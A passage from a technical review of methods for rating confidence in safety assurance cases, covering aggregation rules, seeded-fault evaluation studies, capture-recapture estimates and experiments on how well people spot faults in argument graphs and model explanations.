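An analyst who is almost certain that the list is incomplete would still be 86 per cent confident in the system. The three results lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.036, so a sensitivity analysis would rank this input as unimportant. An auditor who knows that unlisted hazards can cause accidents should take the low slope as a sign that the network is wrong.

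In some counterexamples, the model leaves out a dependence between inputs. The SERENE project's method includes a network pattern that uses two separate variables for how often a system fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with four kinds of failure each. The most frequent failure is trivial in the good system and catastrophic in the bad one. The bad system carries about a million times the risk, but the lists of frequencies and severities are the same for both, so the network gives them identical safety ratings. Each number is correct, but the network has no input for which frequency goes with which severity.

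Correct answers to the wrong questions can also mislead. A technique by Sunil Nair and colleagues rates a hazard log using questions about whether different people wrote and verified it, whether there are attendance records for hazard workshops, and whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel". The last question is only about whether the information exists, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could satisfy every question, and their hazard log would get a very high rating.

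These techniques also give an auditor more inputs to check. The technique by Zhao and colleagues needs nine probabilities and a conditional probability table for each step, so a 100-step argument would add 900 probabilities and 100 tables to the register. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such numbers.

A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often. A technique that fails on an extreme argument could still be right about most real ones, but its designers would need evidence to claim this. Apart from one small experiment and one survey of experts, the papers offered mainly worked examples with plausible results.

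### Products and sums of doubts

Averaging suits the 21-hazard claim badly, because a single uncontrolled hazard makes it false. Two simple rules that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in earlier work take this into account. If a parent claim needs all of its subclaims, and c₁ to cₙ are the confidences in them, then the product rule is:

confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

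confidence in parent ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. Barrett and colleagues list the same assumption for the sum-of-doubts rule, but that rule doesn't need it. If the subclaims together guarantee the parent, the parent can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the subclaims' doubts. When the doubts add up to more than 1, the rule gives a confidence of 0.

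Both rules turn many small doubts into one large doubt, though neither lets nineteen good subclaims hide one bad one. Twenty hazards with a confidence of 0.95 each give 0.36 under the product rule and 0 under the sum of doubts. The product would also be 0.36 if nineteen hazards had a confidence of 1 and the last had 0.36 because its evidence was very poor. A manager who sees only the product can't tell these two cases apart.

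Graydon and Holloway found this defect in Cyra and Górski's technique, which multiplies beliefs when every premise is necessary. In one test, the analyst was sure that four of twenty hazards were under control, had very high confidence about thirteen, and had high confidence about three. The result was "very low confidence" that the system was acceptably safe. The result was the same when the analyst was sure about nineteen hazards and had almost no support for the twentieth. Graydon and Holloway count this technique among the six that mask bad evidence, but their worked cases for it show small doubts adding up instead.

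Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The claim was that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Three subclaims supported it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each subclaim had a sideclaim, and another sideclaim covered the step that combined the subclaims, which made seven numbers to estimate. With made-up but moderate estimates, the product rule gave 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave 0.

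They then calculated how high seven equal confidences would have to be for an overall confidence of 95 per cent:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in any of the seven components, given how little is known about such systems. The required figure also rises with the number of components. With 70, the product rule would require about 99.93 per cent for each.

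A low result can still be correct. When Bloomfield and Rushby later returned to this example, they still multiplied the estimates. Detection, revision and removal must all succeed in turn, and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them is exact. Excluding the sideclaim for the joining step, the result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.22. If that figure is too low, the problem is in the estimates or the plan.

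Averages and products disagree partly because they measure different things. If twenty independent hazards each have a 0.95 probability of being under control, the product, 0.36, is the probability that all twenty are under control. The risk-weighted average, 0.95, is the expected share of the risk that is under control. Both figures can be right, so a summary needs to state what its figure measures.

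### Checking the argument before calculating

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method and a reply to Graydon and Holloway's criticisms. In the method, reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound and whether any defeater raised against it still stands. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes both checks. The calculation depends on how the subclaims support the parent claim, and reviewers multiply its result by their confidence in the sideclaim.

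For the example with hazards A and B, the sideclaim is that the hazard list is complete. If the combined confidence in the two subclaims is 0.90 and the confidence in the list is 0.85, the result is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, whereas the criticised technique gives 0.895. This is an improvement because doubt about missing hazards now lowers the figure. If confidence in the list were 0.1 per cent, the result would be 0.09 per cent, although reviewers should reject such an argument before calculating anything.

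The reply to the 21-hazard case relies on the earlier review. A reviewer would not accept that hazard 20 is under control, so the top claim would be unsupported and the calculation would not be run. Ayoub and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013, that any premise that could defeat an argument by itself should be checked directly, without aggregation.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including theirs, are "not particularly sensitive" to one weak subclaim among many. Protection therefore depends on a reviewer noticing the fault. If nobody finds the wrong premises in the theorem prover, hazard 20 stays at 0.8 and the top claim stays at 0.801, because no formula can correct for a mistake that has not changed any of its inputs.

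A weak claim that reviewers have accepted is a harder case. Suppose there are twenty equally weighted hazards, nineteen with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.60. The average is 0.93, compared with 0.95 if all twenty were rated 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their numerical assessment will bring such claims to light, but a reader would have to look at the individual ratings to find the 0.60, because the average doesn't reveal it. They suggest the product and sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, and in this example the product of the confidences does fall from 0.36 to 0.23.

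Multiplying by the confidence in a sideclaim can also exaggerate doubt. In one example, testing gives 0.95 confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate automated analysis of the code gives 0.90. If the two methods miss problems independently, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995. Confidence in the sideclaim that they are independent is 0.90, so the method reports 0.995 × 0.90, or about 0.90, which is less than the 0.95 from testing alone. But even if the analysis merely repeated what the tests had covered, confidence would still be 0.95. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.99, so the reported 0.90 is best read as a lower limit.

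The choice of formula is another input that can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to the same three confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims support the parent | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part | Average | 0.85 |
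| Each covers what another already covers | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The last rule is the formula that gave 0.85 for the pump's two belief functions, and it fails in the same way when one source repeats another. An analyst who mistakes necessary steps for independent support could report 0.997 when the evidence guarantees no more than 0.55. The register should therefore include the rule for each step and the reason for choosing it.

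### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries including cars, defence, rail and nuclear power. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters, and 9 had used checklists.

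Barrett and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 interviewees as having a negative view of numerical methods, 5 as having no clear opinion and 1 as positive. Some doubted that one number could reliably capture qualitative evidence, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

One participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of a product. When it first searched a case systematically for doubts, it found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is encouraging evidence for searching for defeaters, but it rests on one person's memory. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their professional contacts, and the interviews recorded experiences and opinions without testing which methods find the most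 faults. Participants complained about the qualitative methods too. One thought that people put too much trust in peer review, and others said it was hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters.

Replacing the figure with a phrase such as "high confidence" would not help, because the phrase can hide the same bad proof. Numbers are also useful in ways that don't depend on their exact value. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using them to compare alternative arguments and to find where more evidence would help most. A decision to approve a system requires more information than the figure alone.

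### What to show beside the figure

For the pump, a summary could look like this:

```
Probability that the bearing is faulty: 0.78
Method: Bayes' rule, findings treated as independent
Decision: open the pump (threshold 0.50)

WEAKEST LEAF
  "The oil contains metal": a tick on a form, no sample number
  If the tick only repeats the vibration alarm:        0.47

OPEN DEFEATERS
  A fitter may have replaced the bearing recently.
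  If the record confirms this:                         0.26
  A rubbing impeller could cause both findings.
  If 6 pumps in 100 have one:                          0.44

CONDITIONS WITH NO SUPPORT
  The findings are independent, given the bearing's state.
  The list of possible causes is complete.
  Nobody holds other relevant evidence.

CONFLICT BETWEEN FINDINGS
  -0.89 bits (the findings agree)
```

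Each alternative figure comes from changing one thing, and each would reverse the decision. An engineer who sees them has a good reason to phone the maintenance office before opening the pump.

The summary can easily show the lowest leaf rating, which would have exposed the bad proof in the 21-hazard case by putting 0.05 beside the overall figure of 0.765. The lowest-rated leaf may hardly matter, so the summary should also give the effect of losing it. But if nobody has noticed the error, hazard 20 still has a rating of 0.8 and looks like the other proofs. A note that only the author has checked the prover's premises would at least show a reviewer where to start checking.

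Some practitioners worried that resolved defeaters would attract unfair criticism from readers who don't know the method. A summary can list the unresolved defeaters and link to the resolved ones, so a reviewer can still question a dismissal. It should also count the small doubts that the developers have accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby note that ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable even though a hundred are not.

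Agreement between findings is only weak reassurance, as the pump's three hidden faults show, but a large conflict should appear beside the overall confidence figure. When the pump's belief functions include the maintenance record, the conflict mass of 0.68 should appear next to the belief of 0.53.

Colour can make some of this visible at a glance, and Barrett and colleagues recommend visual displays for executives with little technical background. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim as true (green), false (red) or uncertain (orange) instead of giving an overall number. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent and clear, comes from a trusted source and was obtained by a sound method, and someone has looked for evidence against the claim. Otherwise it is uncertain,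 unless the assessors can justify treating it as an assumption, which the diagram marks with its own symbol.

An uncertain leaf makes the top claim uncertain too. In an example from Hafver and colleagues, the top claim is that a machine-learning tool finds cracks in images as well as an expert inspecting the real structure. That claim stays orange, meaning uncertain, because experts might find more cracks in person than in images. In the 21-hazard case, the worthless proof would make the top claim uncertain however the analyst grouped the hazards. The drawback is that one open question produces the same colour at the top as fifty, so a large argument could stay orange for most of its life. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument with unresolved uncertainties, but they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

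A decision-maker also needs to know what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, in which P is the confidence in the argument:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose an argument supports a failure risk of one in a million, confidence in the argument is 0.90, and the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

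## Measuring how auditable a system is

The summary suggested for the pump shows the weakest leaf and the open defeaters beside the figure of 0.78. That ought to help an engineer find a bad input, but only a trial with engineers can show whether it does. The most direct trial is to plant faults in a model, called seeded faults, give the model to people who don't know where the faults are, and count how many they find.

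Two of the twelve confidence techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed had some evidence from human participants, but nobody in either study had to find a fault. Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. These answers were predictions, because the experts had no data on how well the technique works. Survey respondents also sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want.

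Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate how strongly example arguments supported their conclusions, on a five-point scale. They set their formula's parameters from the ratings, then compared its results with the same students' ratings. The typical gap was between 0.66 and 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When a student rated the same argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, so the formula agreed with the students almost as well as they agreed with themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but they object that a formula should be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it. They also object that the students may have judged the arguments wrongly; if so, a formula that matched their ratings would reproduce their mistakes.

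### Planting the faults

A seeded-fault study needs realistic models. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, uses a 207-rule expert system that monitors satellite batteries. It also describes an earlier study in which testing by hand worked very well on a 41-rule system, perhaps only because the system was small enough to test exhaustively. The pump example is far too small for a seeded-fault study because it could also be tested exhaustively.

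The researchers should start from a version that experts have already checked and keep it as a reference. Preece and colleagues listed eight classes of fault, from typing errors to deleted rules. Different people then independently made three faulty versions, each with about 25 faults, and took care not to consider what the tools under test could detect. A study of displays needs the same precaution, because someone who has just drawn an argument graph with a line for independence will readily think of planting a false independence assumption. For a model like the pump's, the faults should include wrong readings, wrong probabilities, repeated reports, missing evidence and missing possibilities.

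Planted faults can be too easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports an objection by John Musa and colleagues that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The best remedy is to reuse real mistakes. In the NASA experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, the researchers reinserted defects that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. A workshop could do the same with errors from its old pump reports.

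Some models should contain no planted faults, and the checkers shouldn't know which. If they know that every model has eight faults, they may keep flagging inputs until they reach eight.

If the study compares a graph with a table, both must contain the same information. The larger pump graph includes a note that the findings must be independent. Without that note, the table's readers would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the format. One way to check that the contents match is to ask someone to rebuild each display from the other.

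The researchers then assign checkers to displays at random and give everyone the same amount of time, so that a display can't look better just because people spent longer on it. No checker should see the same model twice, because people remember the faults they found. Two people who don't know which display a checker used should mark the answers separately.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The markers should score detection, location and correction separately. To detect a fault, a checker only has to say that something is wrong with the model, and if half the models were faulty, a guesser would be right about half the time. Locating and correcting the fault take more knowledge.

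| Planted fault | Located if the checker says | Corrected if the checker says |
|---|---|---|
| The oil finding repeats the vibration report | The technician may have ticked the oil box because of the alarm | The ratio should be 1, not 4 |
| The vibration reading is wrong | The reading doesn't match the sensor's log | Vibration is low, so the ratio is 2/9 |
| The maintenance record is missing | Nothing here covers recent repairs | The record shows a replacement, so multiply by 0.1 |

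Suppose a model has 40 inputs, 8 of them faulty, and two reviewers flag the inputs they think are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs flagged | 12 | 5 |
| Faults found | 6 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 6/32 = 0.19 | 1/32 = 0.03 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| d-prime | 1.56 | 1.86 |

A finds more faults, but anyone can raise their hit rate by flagging more inputs. The last row corrects for this with a measure from signal detection theory:

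d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67. In this model, inputs vary in how suspicious they look to a reviewer, who flags all those above some threshold. Faulty inputs look more suspicious on average than sound ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. It is 0 for someone who flags at random. B has the higher d′, so B is better at telling faulty inputs from sound ones. If B lowered the threshold enough to flag sound inputs as often as A does, B would be expected to find 6.7 of the 8 faults under this model.

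Which reviewer is more useful depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Reviewer A misses two faults and raises six false alarms, while reviewer B misses four and raises one. A does less harm if a missed fault is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is likely if checking a flag takes only a phone call and a missed fault wrecks a pump. B may be the better choice if each flag takes a specialist a day to check.

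For comparing displays, d′ is usually a better measure than the hit rate. A display covered in warnings could make people flag everything, which would raise the hit rate without helping them tell good inputs from bad.

The numbers for one reviewer and one model are very uncertain. If B had raised one more false alarm, B's d′ would have been 1.53, slightly below A's. A study therefore needs many reviewers. It also needs many faults in several models, because if thirty reviewers all miss the same well-hidden fault, that is mostly evidence about that fault.

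### Omissions and the answer key

These scores don't work for omissions because nobody can flag a row that isn't there. The false-alarm rate also requires a count of sound inputs, which for omissions would mean counting everything the model is right to leave out, and nobody can do that.

Using pairs of models avoids this problem, as in Fox and colleagues' test with clinical notes. One group of checkers sees the complete pump model, and another sees it without the maintenance record. The researchers then compare how often each group reports that repair information is missing. They should require a specific answer, since "there may be other evidence" is true of every model. They should also limit the number of suggestions, perhaps to five, because a checker who lists fifty possible gaps will probably include the right one without having noticed it.

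Checkers may also find real faults that nobody planted. Suppose two of A's six false alarms are such faults. The model then has 10 faults, of which A found 8 and B found 4. A's d′ rises to 1.95 and B's falls to 1.58, which reverses the ranking. Before the researchers calculate any scores, someone who doesn't know which display was used should investigate every plausible flag. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) admit that some of the reports they marked as false may have been true defects. They kept the original list to compare their results with earlier experiments.

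### Experiments on software inspection

Software engineers have used seeded defects since at least the 1990s to compare ways of reading documents. These comparisons test whether people find more faults when they approach the same material differently, which is close to the question about displays.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested a method in which each reader of a requirements document takes one role. A tester designs tests for each requirement, a designer sketches a design, and a user writes a manual. The hope is that readers doing different tasks will notice different defects.

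The readers were professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot study in 1994 and 14 in the main run in 1995. Each reviewed some documents in the usual way on the first day, then learned one of the roles and reviewed different documents two days later. Half the readers reviewed the documents in the opposite order. Two documents were generic. One described a cash machine and contained 29 defects, and the other described a parking garage and contained 27. The other two documents came from NASA's own work on flight dynamics. The table gives the percentage of defects found. Basili and colleagues simulated the teams by combining the lists of three people who had worked alone.

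| Run and documents | Individuals, usual method | Individuals, with roles | Teams, usual method | Teams, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| 1995, generic | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

In 1995 the teams with roles did significantly better on both kinds of document, while individuals did so only on the generic ones. This is decent evidence for using roles, but it has one serious weakness. Everyone used the usual method first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had learned a role might keep using it. They suggest repeating the experiment with a control group that never learns one.

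The largest difference in the table is between the two runs, not between roles. Individuals found about 14 per cent of the defects in the NASA documents in 1994 and about half in 1995. Between the runs, the researchers shortened these documents, added practice sessions and moved the readers from their own desks to a classroom. Detection rates are therefore safe to compare only within a study. A rate of 50 per cent for one display and 30 per cent for another in a different study is little evidence that the first display is better.

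Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, had 59 students look for 15 seeded defects in software design diagrams. They randomly assigned each student either a checklist or a role to read from, and allowed 120 minutes. Students with a checklist found 70 per cent of the defects on average, and those with a role found 69 per cent.

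The times suggest that checklist readers found about twice as many defects each as readers with roles, despite the similar percentages. Checklist readers took 63 minutes at 6.2 minutes per defect, or about ten defects each. Readers with roles took 51 minutes at 10.2 minutes per defect, or about five. Each of them read only the diagrams relevant to the role, so their 69 per cent is evidently a share of the defects in those diagrams, not of all 15. This would help explain why simulated teams with checklists found more than teams with roles. The experiment also grouped omissions with superfluous information, so it didn't measure how well either method finds omissions alone.

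Regnell and colleagues tested whether the roles lead people to find different defects. They gave 30 students the cash machine or parking garage document and found no significant difference between testers, designers and users in how many defects they found or which ones. They also list nine earlier experiments on this family of methods. Eight compared a guided method with a checklist or with unguided reading. Five showed an advantage for the guided method, two showed none, and one had different results for its two documents. A single seeded-fault study is therefore unlikely to settle whether argument graphs help.

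### Estimating how many faults remain

Nobody knows how many faults a real system has, so auditors can't calculate a hit rate. Biologists have the same problem when they count animals, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then catch a second sample. If half of the second sample is marked, the first sample was probably about half the population.

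For faults, a second reviewer takes the place of the second sample. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose A and B didn't know how many faults were in the model, and 3 of B's 4 were also among A's 6. The estimated total is 6 × 4 / 3 = 8, which is correct. Together they have found 7, so about one remains. But the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If all 4 of B's faults had been among A's, it would have been 6, suggesting that none were left to find when two remained.

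The formula requires the reviewers to work independently and every fault to be equally easy to find. If the model also had four missing inputs that neither reviewer could have thought of, the true total would be 12, but the estimate would still be 8. Faults that are merely hard to find have a milder effect. Suppose a model has ten easy faults, each of which a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of finding, and ten hard ones, each with a 20 per cent chance. On average, each reviewer finds 10 faults, 6.8 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is about 15 instead of 20.

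Regnell and colleagues published which reader found which defect, so we can test the formula on their data. For the parking garage, the five users together found 19 of the 30 known defects and the five designers found 18, with 15 found by both groups. The estimated total is 19 × 18 / 15 = 22.8. The two groups had found 22 different defects, so by this estimate about one remained, when eight known defects actually remained.

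Even with the testers included, none of the 15 readers found 6 of the defects, and another 15 readers all missed 5 of the 29 in the cash machine document. On average, a reader found about a quarter of the defects. If every defect had been equally easy to find and the readers had worked independently, the two groups would have missed only about one of the 59 defects in total. They missed 11, so adding reviewers is a poor way to find defects that they all tend to overlook.

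Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on the NASA data, where they knew the true number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. They recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, though its median error with three reviewers was still −27 per cent. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that most evaluations recommend the same estimator, but that reports of practical use were lacking. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience.

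The estimate can also be far too high. If A checks only readings and B checks only probabilities, they will find almost no faults in common, which inflates the estimate. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, got estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. An auditor can reasonably keep looking because the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it is low.

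Seeding can also help estimate how many natural faults a reviewer has missed. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, using the share of planted defects that testers find to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 6 of 8 planted faults and 3 real ones, the estimated total is 3 / 0.75 = 4 real faults. If Musa is right that planted faults are easier to find, this estimate is too low. For example, if the reviewer finds only 40 per cent of real faults, the total would be about 3 / 0.4 = 7.5.

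### Students, experts and AI checkers

Experts are expensive, so many researchers use students instead. Basili and colleagues estimated that each developer cost over $1,000 for the two days. Using students seems to make little difference on the generic documents. Regnell's students found 25 per cent of the defects on average, while the NASA developers using the same method found 25 per cent in the pilot and 32 per cent in the main run. Among the developers, years of experience in a role was only weakly related to the number of defects found.

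Almost everyone has used a cash machine and a parking garage. Cruise control was more common in American cars, and Regnell and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why some experiments with a cruise-control document got better results in the United States than others did in Europe. The data couldn't confirm this, but the same problem could plausibly affect audits. A student can notice that two entries have the same source, but may not know that workshops keep maintenance records. A study of missing evidence therefore needs checkers who know the subject.

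An AI checker could take the same test at very little cost. It could also compare all 780 pairs of inputs in a 40-input model, which few people would do. That is a reason to use one in an audit, but it makes the AI's detection rate a poor guide to what people would find.

If the AI finds a planted fault using only the display, the display probably contains enough information to find it, unless the AI remembers the original model from its training. A person might still overlook that fault, or might find one that the AI misses, as the technician would if he remembered ticking the oil box without drawing a sample. Programs also differ in which faults they find. When Preece and colleagues tested a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool, each found faults that the others missed.

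AI checkers could still help narrow down a long list of possible displays before a study with people. Researchers would first have to give the same seeded models to AI checkers and to people, and see whether the displays that help the AI most also help people most. If auditors are going to work with an AI, the study should test them together, because people who trust the AI may stop looking when it reports no faults.

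## What experiments show about people finding faults

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same faulty evidence both as an argument graph and as a numerical summary, then counted the faults they found. The closest experiment compares graphs with text. Others add explanations to a probability display, or have people build the model or the argument themselves. Most of these experiments measure whether people reach the right answer or understand the display, and people can do both without noticing a bad input.

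### Argument graphs against text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether argument graphs help people judge a language model's reasoning. The model wrote its reasons for an answer as an argument map, and a program displayed the map either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. In the graph, each box contained a few keywords and showed the full sentence when the reader pointed at it. Colours distinguished support from objections, and readers could open and close branches. Both versions came from the same map, so any difference in results should be due to the format.

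Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one kind of problem. The verbal problems were logic puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a set of clues. In the visual problems, participants had to identify the figure that completed a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the model's reasons and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15, the model's reasons supported a wrong answer.

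| Graph compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | −14 points | about +11 points |
| Correcting a wrong answer | +13 points | −23 points |
| Rejecting a correct answer | about +3 points | +19 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |

The first three rows are in percentage points. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published interaction terms, and Wang and colleagues don't report either as statistically significant.

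The graphs helped on the verbal problems. Graph readers rejected correct answers only slightly more often, so most of the gain came from telling good reasoning from bad, not from general suspicion. The benefit was larger on hard puzzles, where graph readers accepted wrong answers 20 points less often and corrected them 18 points more often. Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

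On the visual problems, the graphs did harm, even on easy questions. Readers found verbal graphs less usable and more demanding than text, but found visual graphs more engaging and helpful. In both cases they preferred the format that served them worse, so a company that chose its display by user preference would have chosen wrongly.

The verbal result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Its overall p-values were 0.033 and 0.040, and each person judged only five wrong answers. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between puzzles, so one or two unusual puzzles could account for much of the effect.

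### Bad steps and bad inputs

Before the trial, two coders examined 60 sets of reasons that the model had written for wrong answers. They found that 17 per cent lacked necessary evidence, 43 per cent contained false or otherwise bad evidence, and 50 per cent drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence. Some had more than one fault. Bad evidence was especially common in visual problems, and wrong conclusions were most common in verbal ones. Wang and colleagues then chose questions for the trial that reflected this pattern.

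The graphs therefore helped where the typical fault was a bad step and did harm where it was a bad input. Wang and colleagues blame the harm on a mismatch between an abstract graph and a problem about shapes, which is plausible, since participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves. But the experiment can't show whether the kind of problem or the kind of fault caused the harm. It would be worse for an auditor if the cause was the kind of fault, because all three of the pump's hidden faults are bad or missing inputs. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises by looking at the graph alone, but has to look at the picture to check a claim about a shape, just as the engineer has to look at the sensor's log.

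The trial provides little evidence about how well people notice missing evidence. If the 17 per cent rate held, only about one of the five wrong answers each person saw would have lacked evidence. The puzzles also stated every clue in the question, so a careful reader could find an omitted clue by rereading it. The engineer has no such list of everything relevant to the pump and would have to think of the maintenance record unprompted.

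The researchers scored people's final answers, not whether they located the fault, so someone who solved a puzzle independently could correct the model without finding the step where it went wrong. No group saw only a probability or a confidence figure, so the result can't show whether a graph would work better than a single figure like the pump's 0.78.

### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, that tested whether people catch a numerical model's mistakes more often when they can see its workings. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either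 two or eight facts, but its predictions were the same in every version, and everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

In the first experiment, two of the twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model made its largest mistakes on them, pricing them far too high. People who saw the model's weights were less likely to correct these prices than people who saw only its predictions. Yet those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. That model's display listed only the facts it used, so people had to notice for themselves that the number of bedrooms was missing.

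Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that an apartment's combination of rooms was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who saw the weights then corrected the mistakes better than similar people had in the first two experiments. This evidence is weaker because it compares people in different experiments, but the method is easy to copy. An engineer could write down a rough probability for the pump before looking at 0.78.

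Later results are mixed. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists three studies of whether people with explanations notice a model's wrong decisions. People noticed most of them in one study and about half in another, and did worse in the apartment experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model predicted demand for bikes made smaller errors on average, but this was only a descriptive trend. It also concerned overall accuracy, which a display could improve by helping people follow a good model, even if they caught fewer of its mistakes.

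*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) comes closer to an audit. Crowd workers looked for a bug in how a model dealt with missing values, a fault in its data rather than its reasoning. Each group of 20 people saw either the bare predictions or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each input
- a generalised additive model (GAM), which has a separate curve for each input
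- LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single case

People with SHAP or the GAM were consistently more accurate over 15 test cases than people with LIME or the bare predictions. This is direct evidence that the right breakdown of a number can help people find a data fault that isn't visible in the number alone. However, the groups were small, the experiment tested only one type of bug, and none of the displays was an argument graph. The result still suggests that a fair test of argument graphs should compare them with a good numerical breakdown, such as the pump's table of weights in bits, as well as with a single figure.

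### Explaining a Bayesian network

In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* tested explanations of a Bayesian network on people who knew the subject. The network, ALARM, has 37 variables and helps anaesthetists interpret monitor readings during surgery. A second program, INSITE, explains which findings contributed to a conclusion, which conflicted with it, and through what chain of reasoning. Six hospital residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases, half with INSITE's explanations and half with ALARM alone, and wrote down their diagnoses before and after using the computer.

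| Out of 65 assessments in each group | ALARM alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the network as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

Explanations prevented some wrong diagnoses, but Suermondt and Cooper had chosen only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, so someone who always agreed with the computer would have scored perfectly on all ten. Greater confidence helped here, but it could be dangerous if the network were faulty. Suermondt and Cooper list this as an open question.

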